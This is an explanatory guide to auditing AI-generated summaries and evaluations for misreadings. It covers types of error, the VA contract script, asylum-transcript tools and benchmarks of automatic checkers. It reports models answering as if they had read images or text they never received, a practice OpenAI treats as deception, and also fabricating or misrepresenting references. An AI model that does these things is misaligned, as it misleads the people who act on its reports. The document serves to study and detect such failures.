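# Auditing AI summaries and evaluations for misreadings that change the conclusion

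## From source document to conclusion

Organisations use AI systems to read contracts, interview transcripts, medical papers and exam scripts, and to write summaries, grades and recommendations that people act on. The *source* is the material the system has to read, such as a document, recording, data file or transcript. The *conclusion* is the verdict, grade, recommendation or decision that follows from the source or from a summary of it. A *misreading* is a mismatch between the source and the output, including the loss of something the task required. To find out whether a misreading occurred and whether it changed the conclusion, an auditor has to follow the source through several steps, each of which can introduce its own error.

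Suppose a trial of 240 patients finds that a drug reduces pain by 1.8 points in patients under 65 and by 0.2 points in the 70 patients aged 65 or over. Doctors regard 0.2 points as too small a gain to justify a prescription. An AI system's summary of the trial report says that the drug "reduces pain in adults". The system then recommends the drug for a 72-year-old.

The summary left out the one result relevant to a 72-year-old patient. The system didn't make up any numbers, and its sentence is true on average. Weighting the two groups by size gives a reduction of about 1.3 points across all patients: (170 × 1.8 + 70 × 0.2) / 240.

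### The file becomes model input

Before a model can read a file, software has to convert it into text, images or both, and the model never receives anything lost in the conversion. A *parser* converts documents, and speech recognition software transcribes recordings.

PDFs are hard to convert to text because the format is designed to fix how a page looks. *AdaParse* (2025), a paper on a PDF-conversion system, lists substituted words, scrambled characters, corrupted references and entire missing pages among the failures. A wrong digit is harder to notice than a missing page. In *ParseBench-2*, a test of document parsers, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that if a parser alters one figure in a company's accounts, a model that answers from the parsed text may repeat the error as fact. If a parser turned the trial's 0.2 into 2.0, the older patients would appear to gain more than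 the younger ones, and even a model that read the converted text perfectly would recommend the drug.

What the model receives also depends on the file type. Anthropic's *PDF support*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the system turns each page into an image, extracts the text, and gives the model both. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment of PDFs for models that can process images. OpenAI's interface extracts only the text from Word files and slides, leaving out embedded images and charts, so the company advises users to convert such files to PDF first. For spreadsheets, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. If the trial report showed the age comparison only in a bar chart inside a Word file, the summary could agree with every word the model received and still miss the result for older patients.

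The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a document-parsing model, warns that downstream systems read only the parsed text and cannot correct it. This is true of pipelines that pass on only text. If the page image is passed on too, the model reading both has some chance of noticing that a digit in the text differs from the one in the image. In either case, the auditor needs the parsed text as well as the original file, because comparing the summary with the original can reveal an error but cannot show whether the parser or the model made it.

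Splitting a long source can also leave a result in one piece and its qualification in another. Anthropic advises users to split large PDFs, and it accepts up to 600 PDF pages in a request, or 100 if the model's *context window*, the amount of material it can take in at once, is below a million tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

In 2025, a script used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cut documents much more crudely. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wrote it to pick out contracts for cancellation using a language model. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported that the script showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, roughly 2,500 words, so nothing on later pages could affect whether a contract was picked.

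### The model writes a summary or a verdict

A *language model* is a program that generates text one token at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it computes which tokens are likely to follow the text so far. That text includes the instructions (the *prompt*), the converted source and whatever the model has already written. No separate step in this procedure checks a new sentence against the source. The source makes some continuations more likely, but so do the wording of the prompt and the patterns of the training data. For example, the phrase "reduces pain in adults" is typical of drug trial reports.

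When a model draws a conclusion from a source document, it can take a number from the wrong place or apply a result for some patients to all of them. Lavingia's prompt asked for the total value of each contract, and the model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. ProPublica traced wrong amounts to two causes. In some cases the model misread the page and picked up an irrelevant number. In others the script had supplied an outdated version of the contract, which the model may have reported correctly. An auditor who checked only the amounts against a public database would not be able to tell which cause produced an error.

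When a large language model (LLM) grades, ranks or classifies other work, including the output of other models, it acts as an *AI judge*. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the judge as part of a pipeline that runs from designing the input to processing the output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives standard input templates in which the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or scores a response against a reference answer. In the single-score template, the judge writes a step-by-step analysis and then a number from 1 to 10.

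*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, uses a reference-answer judge. GPT-5.4-mini receives the task, a reference solution and the solution to grade, always in that order and with no indication of who or what wrote the solution it is grading. It scores several dimensions of the work, and these scores add up to a raw score out of 100, which becomes a grade on the German scale of 0 to 18. The judge must answer in a fixed, machine-readable format. If an answer breaks the format, the system tries again and records a failure if the answer is still unreadable. A judge like this can misread the task, the reference, the candidate's work or the grading rubric. The software around it can also introduce an error after a correct reading, for instance by putting a score in the wrong field.

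Many models write out intermediate steps with or before the answer, and this text is the *chain of thought*. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the process as

T, A = M(x, C)

where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces the reasoning text T and the answer A. Users first obtained T by showing the model worked examples or by asking it to think step by step. Newer *reasoning models* produce it without such a request.

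An auditor would like to read T to find where the two age groups became "adults", but this is usually impossible with the large commercial models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, another page of its documentation, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A user can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models omit even that by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw text hidden and a summary available on request. So an auditor who consults the reasoning is reading another AI summary, this time without access to its source.

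"Faithfulness" has two meanings in this field, and Wang and colleagues observe that many researchers confuse them. *Source faithfulness* is how far an output agrees with its source. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, uses a test that passes a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. *Reasoning faithfulness* is how far a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates it from plausibility, because fluent and persuasive reasoning can fail to capture the computation that led to the answer.

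*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The document supports the answer, but the model may have drawn the answer from its training and matched a document to it afterwards. Similarly, the system in the drug case could cite the trial as its reason even if it would have recommended the drug without the trial.

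### Somebody acts on the output

Britain's Home Office has tried out a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, cites a legal opinion that such tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index the existing text. This matters because an official using an index still has to go back to the transcript, but may read a summary instead of it.

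In the parliamentary answer *Asylum* (2026), the minister of state, Alex Norris, called the AI tool that summarises transcripts in asylum claims an aid to casework and wrote that decision-makers have to read all the evidence in a claim. An official who does so can catch a misreading in the summary. But the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents the tool as a way to speed up work that takes officials substantial time, including analysing transcripts. The more of that time the summary saves, the less likely anyone is to compare it closely with the transcript.

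Sometimes a model's output goes to another program, or back to the same model, instead of to a person. Lavingia's script extracted the details of a contract and then made a second pass, over the same 10,000 characters, to determine whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one that the department could cancel. For one contract, the model labelled every field "not found" but still returned "munchable", assuming that the contract covered administrative or support services. It actually covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to reposition patients. A person who saw a row of empty fields would probably have stopped there, but a program that collects only the verdict would not. Lavingia told ProPublica that he knew others would vet the list before any final decision, and that VA staff later corrected errors in the extracted details.

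### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of such a chain checks whether the system misread the source, whether the conclusion depended on the misreading, and whether the error matters under a stated standard. Each question needs its own check, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

In the drug case, the system had to advise a 72-year-old patient, so it misread its source when it left the result for that age group out of its summary. To check whether the recommendation depended on the omission, the auditor restores the missing result and derives the recommendation again. A reduction of only 0.2 points is not a good reason to recommend the drug, so the recommendation did depend on the misreading. Seventy patients are too few to prove that the drug is useless at 72, but recommending it required evidence in the drug's favour.

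If the patient were 40, an auditor who compared the summary with the trial report would find the same omission. Correcting this misreading would not change the recommendation, however, because the trial found a reduction of 1.8 points in patients under 65.

Whether an error matters is a separate question, and the answer depends on the rule for counting errors. Suppose the 72-year-old's clinic has a written rule that counts an error only if it changes what a patient takes, and this patient already takes the drug at the same dose for another illness. The recommendation was wrong and rested on a misreading, but the error doesn't matter under the clinic's rule, though it would under a rule that counts any false statement about a patient's likely benefit.

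Law and accounting have their own tests for whether an error matters. For document parsing, Doulcet and colleagues use a "severity policy" that classifies each type of error as critical, major, minor or benign according to its consequences for the intended use. Writing 1,250 as 1,350 deserves a substantial penalty, but dropping the comma should not be penalized. They describe the policy as expert judgment, not measurement, and let users assign other levels. Two auditors can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree on whether an error matters, which is a good reason to set the standard before anyone knows what the audit will find.

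The VA contracts show how much the questions differ in practice. The model correctly described a contract for internet service but labeled it "munchable" because of an instruction in the prompt to cancel whatever did not directly support patient care. Comparing the output with the source would not have exposed the fault in that instruction. The model also clearly mistook irrelevant numbers for contract values, but it is unclear how that affected its verdicts. ProPublica found some form of the phrase "direct patient care" in nearly every justification, which suggests that the amounts had little effect on the verdicts. But the model also wrote those justifications, and they may not reflect how it reached its verdicts. A better test would be to correct the amounts, run the second pass again and count how many verdicts change.

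## What counts as a misreading

A system misreads its source when its output attributes a claim to the source that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The output can do this explicitly or by relying on the claim as if it came from the source. A system also misreads its source when its output omits something that the source contains and the task required.

"System" means the parser, the script and the model together. When the VA script cut a contract short, the system misread the contract even if the model read every character it received. "Source" means the material the task called for, so a system asked to summarise this year's contract has misread it if it summarises last year's version. What the task required depends on who is asking. A journalist who wants one sentence about the painkiller trial doesn't need the age groups, but a doctor with a 72-year-old patient does. Before comparing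 the output with the source, an auditor should write down which file is the source, what the output had to contain and how much inference the task allowed.

### Errors of other kinds

A summary can be false without misreading anything. Suppose the trial report misprints the reduction in older patients as 0.2 points, when the true figure was 2.0. A summary that repeats the 0.2 is wrong about the drug, but it represents the report accurately. If a model instead wrote 2.0 because the correct figure was in its training data, it would have misread the report even though the figure is true. That output might help the patient, but nobody who checked it against the report could tell where the number came from, and the next figure the model recalls from training might be out of date.

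In faulty reasoning, the system reads the facts correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 stated that no randomised trials existed and that all the data were observational, but answered "yes" when the right label was "no evidence".

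Defensible interpretation is harder to separate from misreading, because a source supports more than it states. A report on 170 patients under 65 and 70 older ones supports the claim that most patients were under 65, even if it never says so. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose the label "inferential support" for cases where a source supports a claim through an inference that the answer spells out. The same requirement works outside law, because it lets readers examine and reject an inference they might otherwise take for the source's own words. If two competent readers with the same source and task still disagree about a claim, the auditor should record the disagreement rather than classify the claim as a defensible interpretation or a misreading.

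### The types, with a case of each

The plainest type is *contradiction*, where the output conflicts with the source. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 phone calls from early 2024 in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the calls and GPT-4o summarised the transcripts. Two of the 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order.

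Seven summaries included a time that nobody had mentioned in the call, which is an *unsupported addition*. This happened partly because the prompt required the number of minutes since the chest pain started and had no option for calls in which no one said.

An *omission* is harder to notice because the reader has to know what is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors at UC San Diego Health to try a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes, and collected written comments on 147 summaries. One doctor pointed out that a summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. These are counts of comments, not error rates, and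 doctors who did not reread every note would have overlooked some omissions. Kahl and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of 100 emergency department summaries, 47% of which left out clinically relevant information.

A *changed number or negation* can reverse a finding while the rest of the sentence stays the same. The inflated VA contract values are an example of a changed number. For negation, *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 sometimes relied too heavily on phrases such as "no significant" and classified positive results as negative.

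In a *wrong attribution*, the output credits a source with a claim that the source doesn't contain. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a 2024 examination for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. The model did at least as well as senior trainees, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some cited for correct answers with sound reasoning. Only the misrepresented references are misreadings, because a fabricated reference has no text to misread.

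*Use of the wrong record* happened in the VA audit when the script supplied an outdated version of a contract. Similar records make the same error more likely. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested four models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, on synthetic financial texts full of easily confused entities. Each model responded to each prompt ten times. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, the study's software grouped all ten responses as having the same meaning, so asking the model again would have exposed very few of the errors. The figure may overstate how consistent the errors were, because the software grouped texts by overall similarity and could have grouped summaries that differed only in a company's name.

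The remaining two types, *widened scope* and *input that never reached the model*, need longer explanations. A single error can belong to several types. For example, the summary "Reduces pain in adults" omits the result for older patients and also widens the scope of the result for younger ones. The auditor can file the error under either type, as long as the record shows which words in the source would correct it.

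### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary widens the scope of a finding when it applies the finding to more people, times or situations than the source did. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*) measured how often this happens. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarize 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full-length clinical articles, which produced 4,900 summaries. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six in March 2025.

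Two experts then checked each text's statements of results for *generics* (claims about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"), the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample studied ("reduces" instead of "reduced"), and recommendations to act. A text with any of these counted as "generalized". A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them by the same criteria, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

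One abstract, for example, concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, "was superior to placebo" in improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe".

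For 100 medical abstracts, the table shows how many summaries introduced a broad claim absent from the abstract. The simple prompt contained only a request for a summary. The systematic prompt included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model (tested March 2025) | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
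|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

None of these models made the opposite error, a summary narrower than its abstract, more than seven times in 100. Across all ten models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds compared with the simple prompt, although it lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

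Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts, and they suggest using Claude for this work. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the comparison used only 100 abstracts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained generalized conclusions 40 times, compared with 20 for the abstracts. They also found that newer models tended to do worse, although ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralized less than the older ChatGPT-4o.

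Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with people using the 100 full-length articles, each of which had a summary by a medical expert in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times those for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, the models did not necessarily produce five times as many such summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, about 76% of the models' would have. The comparison left out Claude, and specialists who write for other specialists may be more careful than most human summarisers.

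Press offices have reasons to simplify. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the announcement from Peters's own university, Utrecht, presents the 73% as the share of cases in which models produce "inaccurate conclusions". The study measured whether the models' wording was broader than the source's, and explicitly did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The figure also came from one model with one prompt.

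In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch questions whether broader wording is an error at all. He accepts that the models drift from the wording of abstracts but objects that the study cannot distinguish exaggeration from fair inference. The study's examples support his objection. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Another reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Both count as overgeneralization, but only the second would lead a doctor to believe that the treatment works. So the percentages in the table measure changes in wording, and the share of summaries that would mislead a reader is probably lower.

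Grawitch also argues that abstracts are an unfairly cautious baseline, because authors generalise more freely in their discussion sections. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) gives some evidence against this. Its LLM usually read the main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, at least outside the social sciences and humanities, though the study covered only one model and one publisher's journals. The full-length articles weaken the objection further, because the models had the discussion as well as the abstract, and their odds of a generalised conclusion were still more than six times those of the articles themselves.

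Whether a generalisation counts as a misreading can depend largely on what the user asked for. If they asked only for a summary, the model should state the paper's claims exactly as strongly as the paper does. The model may generalise when asked what a paper means for patients, but it should mark where it does so.

The evidence on newer models is thin. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the same generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls this result anecdotal, and it covers only one article. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate one-sentence research conclusions. Laypeople rated generic claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular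 events" as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This is consistent with the bias persisting, but rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary. Neither work repeats the 2025 experiment, whose percentages describe models that have since been replaced. The choice of prompts is another gap. Rollwage, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

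### Input that never reached the model

A model can't use material it never received, such as the images that OpenAI's interface drops from Word files, and the software around it often gives no warning that something is missing. The chart-review tool in San Diego had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. Doctors commented on technical limits of this kind 27 times, and one complained that the summary covered only two notes. The hospital tested the tool in August and September 2024, but the vendor had built it on the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. Kahl and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000 tokens. An auditor therefore has to find out the limit of the installed product, which may be much lower than the newest model's.

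Missing input does more harm because models don't reliably stop when they have nothing to read. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* tested this by removing text step by step from reports of cancer trials and asking three models to classify the trials. With the full input, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were both right 96% of the time. With only the title, GPT-5.2 was right 82% of the time and Gemini 88%. A title can legitimately reveal a lot about a trial, but Gemini still returned a valid classification 97.2% of the time when it received only the DOI, the code that identifies an article.

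The study required single-token answers, which left the models little room to indicate that the text was missing. Many automated systems use similar formats. A field that accepts only "yes" or "no" will contain one of them even when the file failed to load, so it needs a third value for missing input.

Images can go missing in the same way. OpenAI tested for this by removing the images from prompts that asked about them and checking whether the model answered anyway. OpenAI treats such answers as a form of deception, and it later ran the deception tests from its GPT-5 system card on GPT-5.4 Thinking. For an auditor, the model's motive matters less than the fact that the answer looks like a reading of the image. The answer may be correct if the question contains enough clues or the model remembers the figure from training. Comparing the answer with the original file would then reveal no error,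 and only a record of what the software sent to the model would show that the image was missing.

### Hard cases

One of the five comments about erroneous information in San Diego concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Its severity helps doctors decide whether to replace the valve. The doctor who compared the summary with the chart wrote that the stenosis was "Severe" in the cardiology assessment but "moderate" in the summary. In their discussion, Kahl and colleagues write that the summary "substituted 'severe' for 'moderate'", which, read strictly, means the reverse. The doctor's comment is the better evidence because the doctor had both texts open.

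Either way the summary contradicts the assessment, but understating the stenosis could delay treatment, while overstating it could lead to tests or surgery that the patient doesn't need. The type of misreading is also uncertain, because the same comment mentions a progress note that reviewed earlier heart scans. If one of those scans showed moderate stenosis, the model may have copied an old finding correctly but presented it as current, which is use of the wrong record. Checking this would require the patient's notes, which are confidential.

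Several times in the transfer calls, the referring doctor said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. This is a misreading even if a nurse gave the drug a minute after the call ended, because no one on the call said it had been given. It is also dangerous, because a doctor at the receiving hospital might withhold the drug, believing the patient had already had it. Wrenn and colleagues point out that nothing else in the summary would help that doctor check.

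In another call, the referring doctor mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, and the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, which nobody had stated as a diagnosis. The raters marked it as a hallucination because the study defined that as anything the audio couldn't verify, but Wrenn and colleagues regard many such inferences as clinically reasonable. Either view can be right, depending on how the summary words the inference. "Confused, with a history of cirrhosis; possibly hepatic encephalopathy" would be a defensible interpretation, because it gives the facts and marks the guess. Listing hepatic encephalopathy among the patient's diagnoses would be an unsupported addition, because it implies that a doctor had made the diagnosis. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring fabrications and valid inferences separately in future. This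 would have helped their raters, since the two doctors who scored each summary gave the same mark only 62% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.19.

A legal citation can be real and relevant but still fail to support the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure allows 60 days because a federal agency is a party. But an answer that wrongly says yes can cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. Checking only that the cited rule exists and concerns appeal deadlines would not catch the error.

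Taranukhin and Shwartz sort such cases with finer labels than "supported" and "unsupported". A source may support only a narrower claim, contradict the claim, not address it, or fall outside the claim's scope because of the jurisdiction, the date or the parties. They tried the labels on 42 pairs of claims and authorities from 18 answers they wrote by hand. This test shows that the labels can distinguish sources that support a claim from sources that merely exist, but it does not measure how often any AI system makes the error.

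The 30-day answer is a misreading only if the system had the text of Rule 4. In that case, it missed the relevant paragraph and read the one it cited too broadly. If it had no text and answered from memory, the error is a false statement about the law with a citation attached, and an auditor can test only whether the cited rule supports the claim. Either way, someone who believed the answer on day 40 would give up an appeal they still had 20 days to file.

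## Checking an output against its source

To find misreadings, an auditor compares the output with its source one *claim* at a time. A claim is a statement that can be checked against the source on its own. *Checkers*, the people or programs that do this, make mistakes, so the auditor has to know how many errors a checker misses and how many of the errors it reports are not real.

### From claims to a score

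*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) published the prompts for a typical automatic procedure. The procedure checked a language model's answers to 160 questions about heart disease against four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines.

The first step is to split the output into claims that each state one fact. A sentence that gives the painkiller's effect in both age groups becomes two claims, because a system could get one right and the other wrong. Search software then finds the source passages relevant to each claim. The cardiology system retrieved the five passages closest in meaning to the claim, but a source as short as the trial report would fit in the prompt whole.

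A second model reads each claim with the passages found for it and decides whether they support it, contradict it or don't contain enough to judge. Masimov and colleagues told this model to use only those passages, name the most relevant one and give a one-sentence reason, which leaves a record a person can inspect. A claim marked "not enough to judge" may be an unsupported addition, or the search may have missed the right passage, so someone has to check the full source before counting it as an error.

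The last step is to divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked. The result, called the *supported share*, is a common measure of source faithfulness. It gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong publication year, so an auditor needs the list of failed claims as well as the share.

In the drug trial, a strict checker might object to "reduces pain in adults" because the trial found almost no benefit in older adults. But suppose the system had written a more careful summary: "The trial enrolled 240 patients. Across all of them, the drug reduced pain by an average of 1.3 points." The trial report supports both claims, so the supported share is 100%. A doctor who relied on this summary could still prescribe the drug to the 72-year-old.

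Even a more accurate checker would miss omitted facts, because the procedure only examines sentences in the output. Omissions can also raise the score. A summary with four correct claims and one wrong one scores 80%, but it would score 100% if the system deleted everything except one correct claim.

### The reverse check

To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the source, list the facts that the task requires and look for each one in the output. For the 72-year-old patient, the check of the more careful summary looks like this:

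| Key fact in the trial report | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The trial had 240 patients | Yes |
| 70 of them were aged 65 or over | No |
| In that group, the drug reduced pain by 0.2 points | No |
| In patients under 65, it reduced pain by 1.8 points | No |

The summary contains one of the four facts and lacks the one that should decide the prescription.

The result of a check for omissions depends largely on which facts the summary is required to include. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and human annotators looked for omissions under two rules. About 30% of the summaries failed the looser rule, which required them to mention every turn of the conversation except greetings, but not every detail of each turn. When any missing detail counted as an omission, 73% failed. Ramnath and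 colleagues call this stricter rule unrealistic, since a summary has to leave something out. Most of the missed turns came from the middle of the conversation, so an auditor with little time might start there.

The auditor should write the list before reading the summary, because people easily accept a fluent summary's selection of facts. A model can draft the list, but a model that left the older patients out of its summary may leave them out of the list too. For decisions with serious consequences, a person who knows the task should write the list or at least correct it.

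Checking the source for information the output left out takes extra work, but omissions can be much more common than inventions. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), Nirujan, Patil and colleagues had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports. They found missing information in about 48% of the summary sections and fabricated content in about 12%. The limit of 90 or 180 tokens per summary must have forced some of the omissions, but many real systems have length limits too.

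### Kinds of checker

An *entailment model* is a fairly small language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It takes little compute to run but gives a score without an explanation. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared several automatic scores for 120 short promotional hotel summaries with the share of human annotators who had found an error in each summary. The correlation was 0.08 for an older entailment model and 0.67 for a newer one, where 1 would mean the score ranked the summaries exactly as the annotators did.

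Counting how many of a summary's words also appeared in the hotel's description reached 0.63. This method can work when errors bring in new words, but it would score "does not reduce pain" nearly the same as "reduces pain". *LongNovel* (2026), a test of checkers on summaries of fiction, points out that many entailment models accept only short inputs and therefore miss errors in summaries of long texts.

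A *question-and-answer checker* writes questions, answers each one from the source and again from the output, and compares the answers. Questions based on the output test its claims, while questions based on the source can expose omissions. For example, a summary has left out a result if "By how much did the drug reduce pain in patients aged 65 or over?" can be answered from the trial report but not from the summary. *LongNovel* describes this method but doesn't include it among the checkers it compares, so how well the method would do against current AI judges is unclear.

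An AI judge can compare the output with its source and check for each type of error on a list. *DIAL-SUMMER* lists ten types, including words attributed to the wrong speaker and statements linked to the wrong thing. The list also covers summaries that present what a speaker said as fact. In an asylum interview, for example, "he was in prison in 2019" and "he said that he was in prison in 2019" are different claims.

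The auditor can also require the checker to quote the source for every verdict. In *InFi-Check* (2026), Bai, Si and colleagues trained a small Llama model to check text sentence by sentence, quoting its evidence and identifying the type of each error, explaining it and correcting it. The model was 91% accurate on their benchmark, compared with 70% for a version trained without the quotations. Ordinary software can easily verify quotations by searching the source for the exact words. But a quotation can be real and still not support the verdict, as happened with the rule on 30-day appeals and a claim against a federal agency.

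Human experts can judge whether a difference in wording changes the meaning, but non-experts may be less reliable. Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in hotel summaries and included two obvious errors as attention checks. One was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed. Specialists from the hotel business reviewed a sample of the passages that workers had marked and found no error in slightly over half. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly in a long description.

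AI judges did not identify errors reliably. GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few, although those were accurate. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

### How much current checkers catch

The *sensitivity* of a checker is the share of real errors that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of correct items that it leaves unflagged. A checker that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither figure is useful without the other. Many studies report *balanced accuracy*. When the checker only has to say whether there is an error, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 50%.

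Ramnath and colleagues gave AI judges a definition and examples of one error type at a time. The table shows the balanced accuracy of two of the judges in deciding whether a summary contained the error.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a turn | 83% | 60% |
| Puts turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Presents what a speaker said as fact | 78% | 57% |
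| Adds an outside explanation | 73% | 73% |
| Names the wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Links the wrong items | 69% | 54% |
| Reports something nobody said | 63% | 65% |
| Changes the meaning | 55% | 52% |

Neither judge did much better than chance at detecting changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerated more change than the annotators, whose standard was moderately harsh. If so, some of the misses are changes the models noticed but judged acceptable. An auditor who uses an AI judge should give it examples of changes that are too small to count.

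A detailed list of error types only slightly helped some models decide whether a summary contained any hallucination. The *DIAL-SUMMER* list raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy on this task from 66% to 67% and Claude's from 65% to 68%, but it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's. The list is still useful to reviewers because it shows them what kinds of error to look for.

*InFi-Check* reports much better results for two checkers that Bai and colleagues trained on material similar to the test texts. They used language models to place *seeded errors*, known errors that test whether a checker finds them, in texts written from news and encyclopedia articles. Checkers had to choose among six types of error and "no error". The two trained checkers averaged 91% and 92% across these categories, compared with 49% for GPT-5. GPT-5 recognised only 41% of the correct texts as correct, so it would raise many false alarms.

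The gap closed on FRANK, an older collection in which people had marked the errors that summarisation systems made on their own. GPT-5 and the better of the trained checkers both scored about 77% there. The scoring on FRANK was easier because it merged the error types, but this doesn't explain why the trained checkers did worse, since one of them still scored 93% on the seeded errors with the types merged. That checker had probably learned, in part, to recognise how Bai and colleagues seeded errors.

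Bai and colleagues tested for this by having a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the seeded errors. Their checkers still scored about 81%, compared with 45% for the best untrained model. This shows that the checkers don't depend on one model's style. They may still depend on the recipes for making errors, such as swapping two names or reversing cause and effect, because DeepSeek followed the same ones. An auditor offered a checker with high accuracy should ask whether the errors in the test were natural or seeded, and whether they included omissions, which have no category in the *InFi-Check* list.

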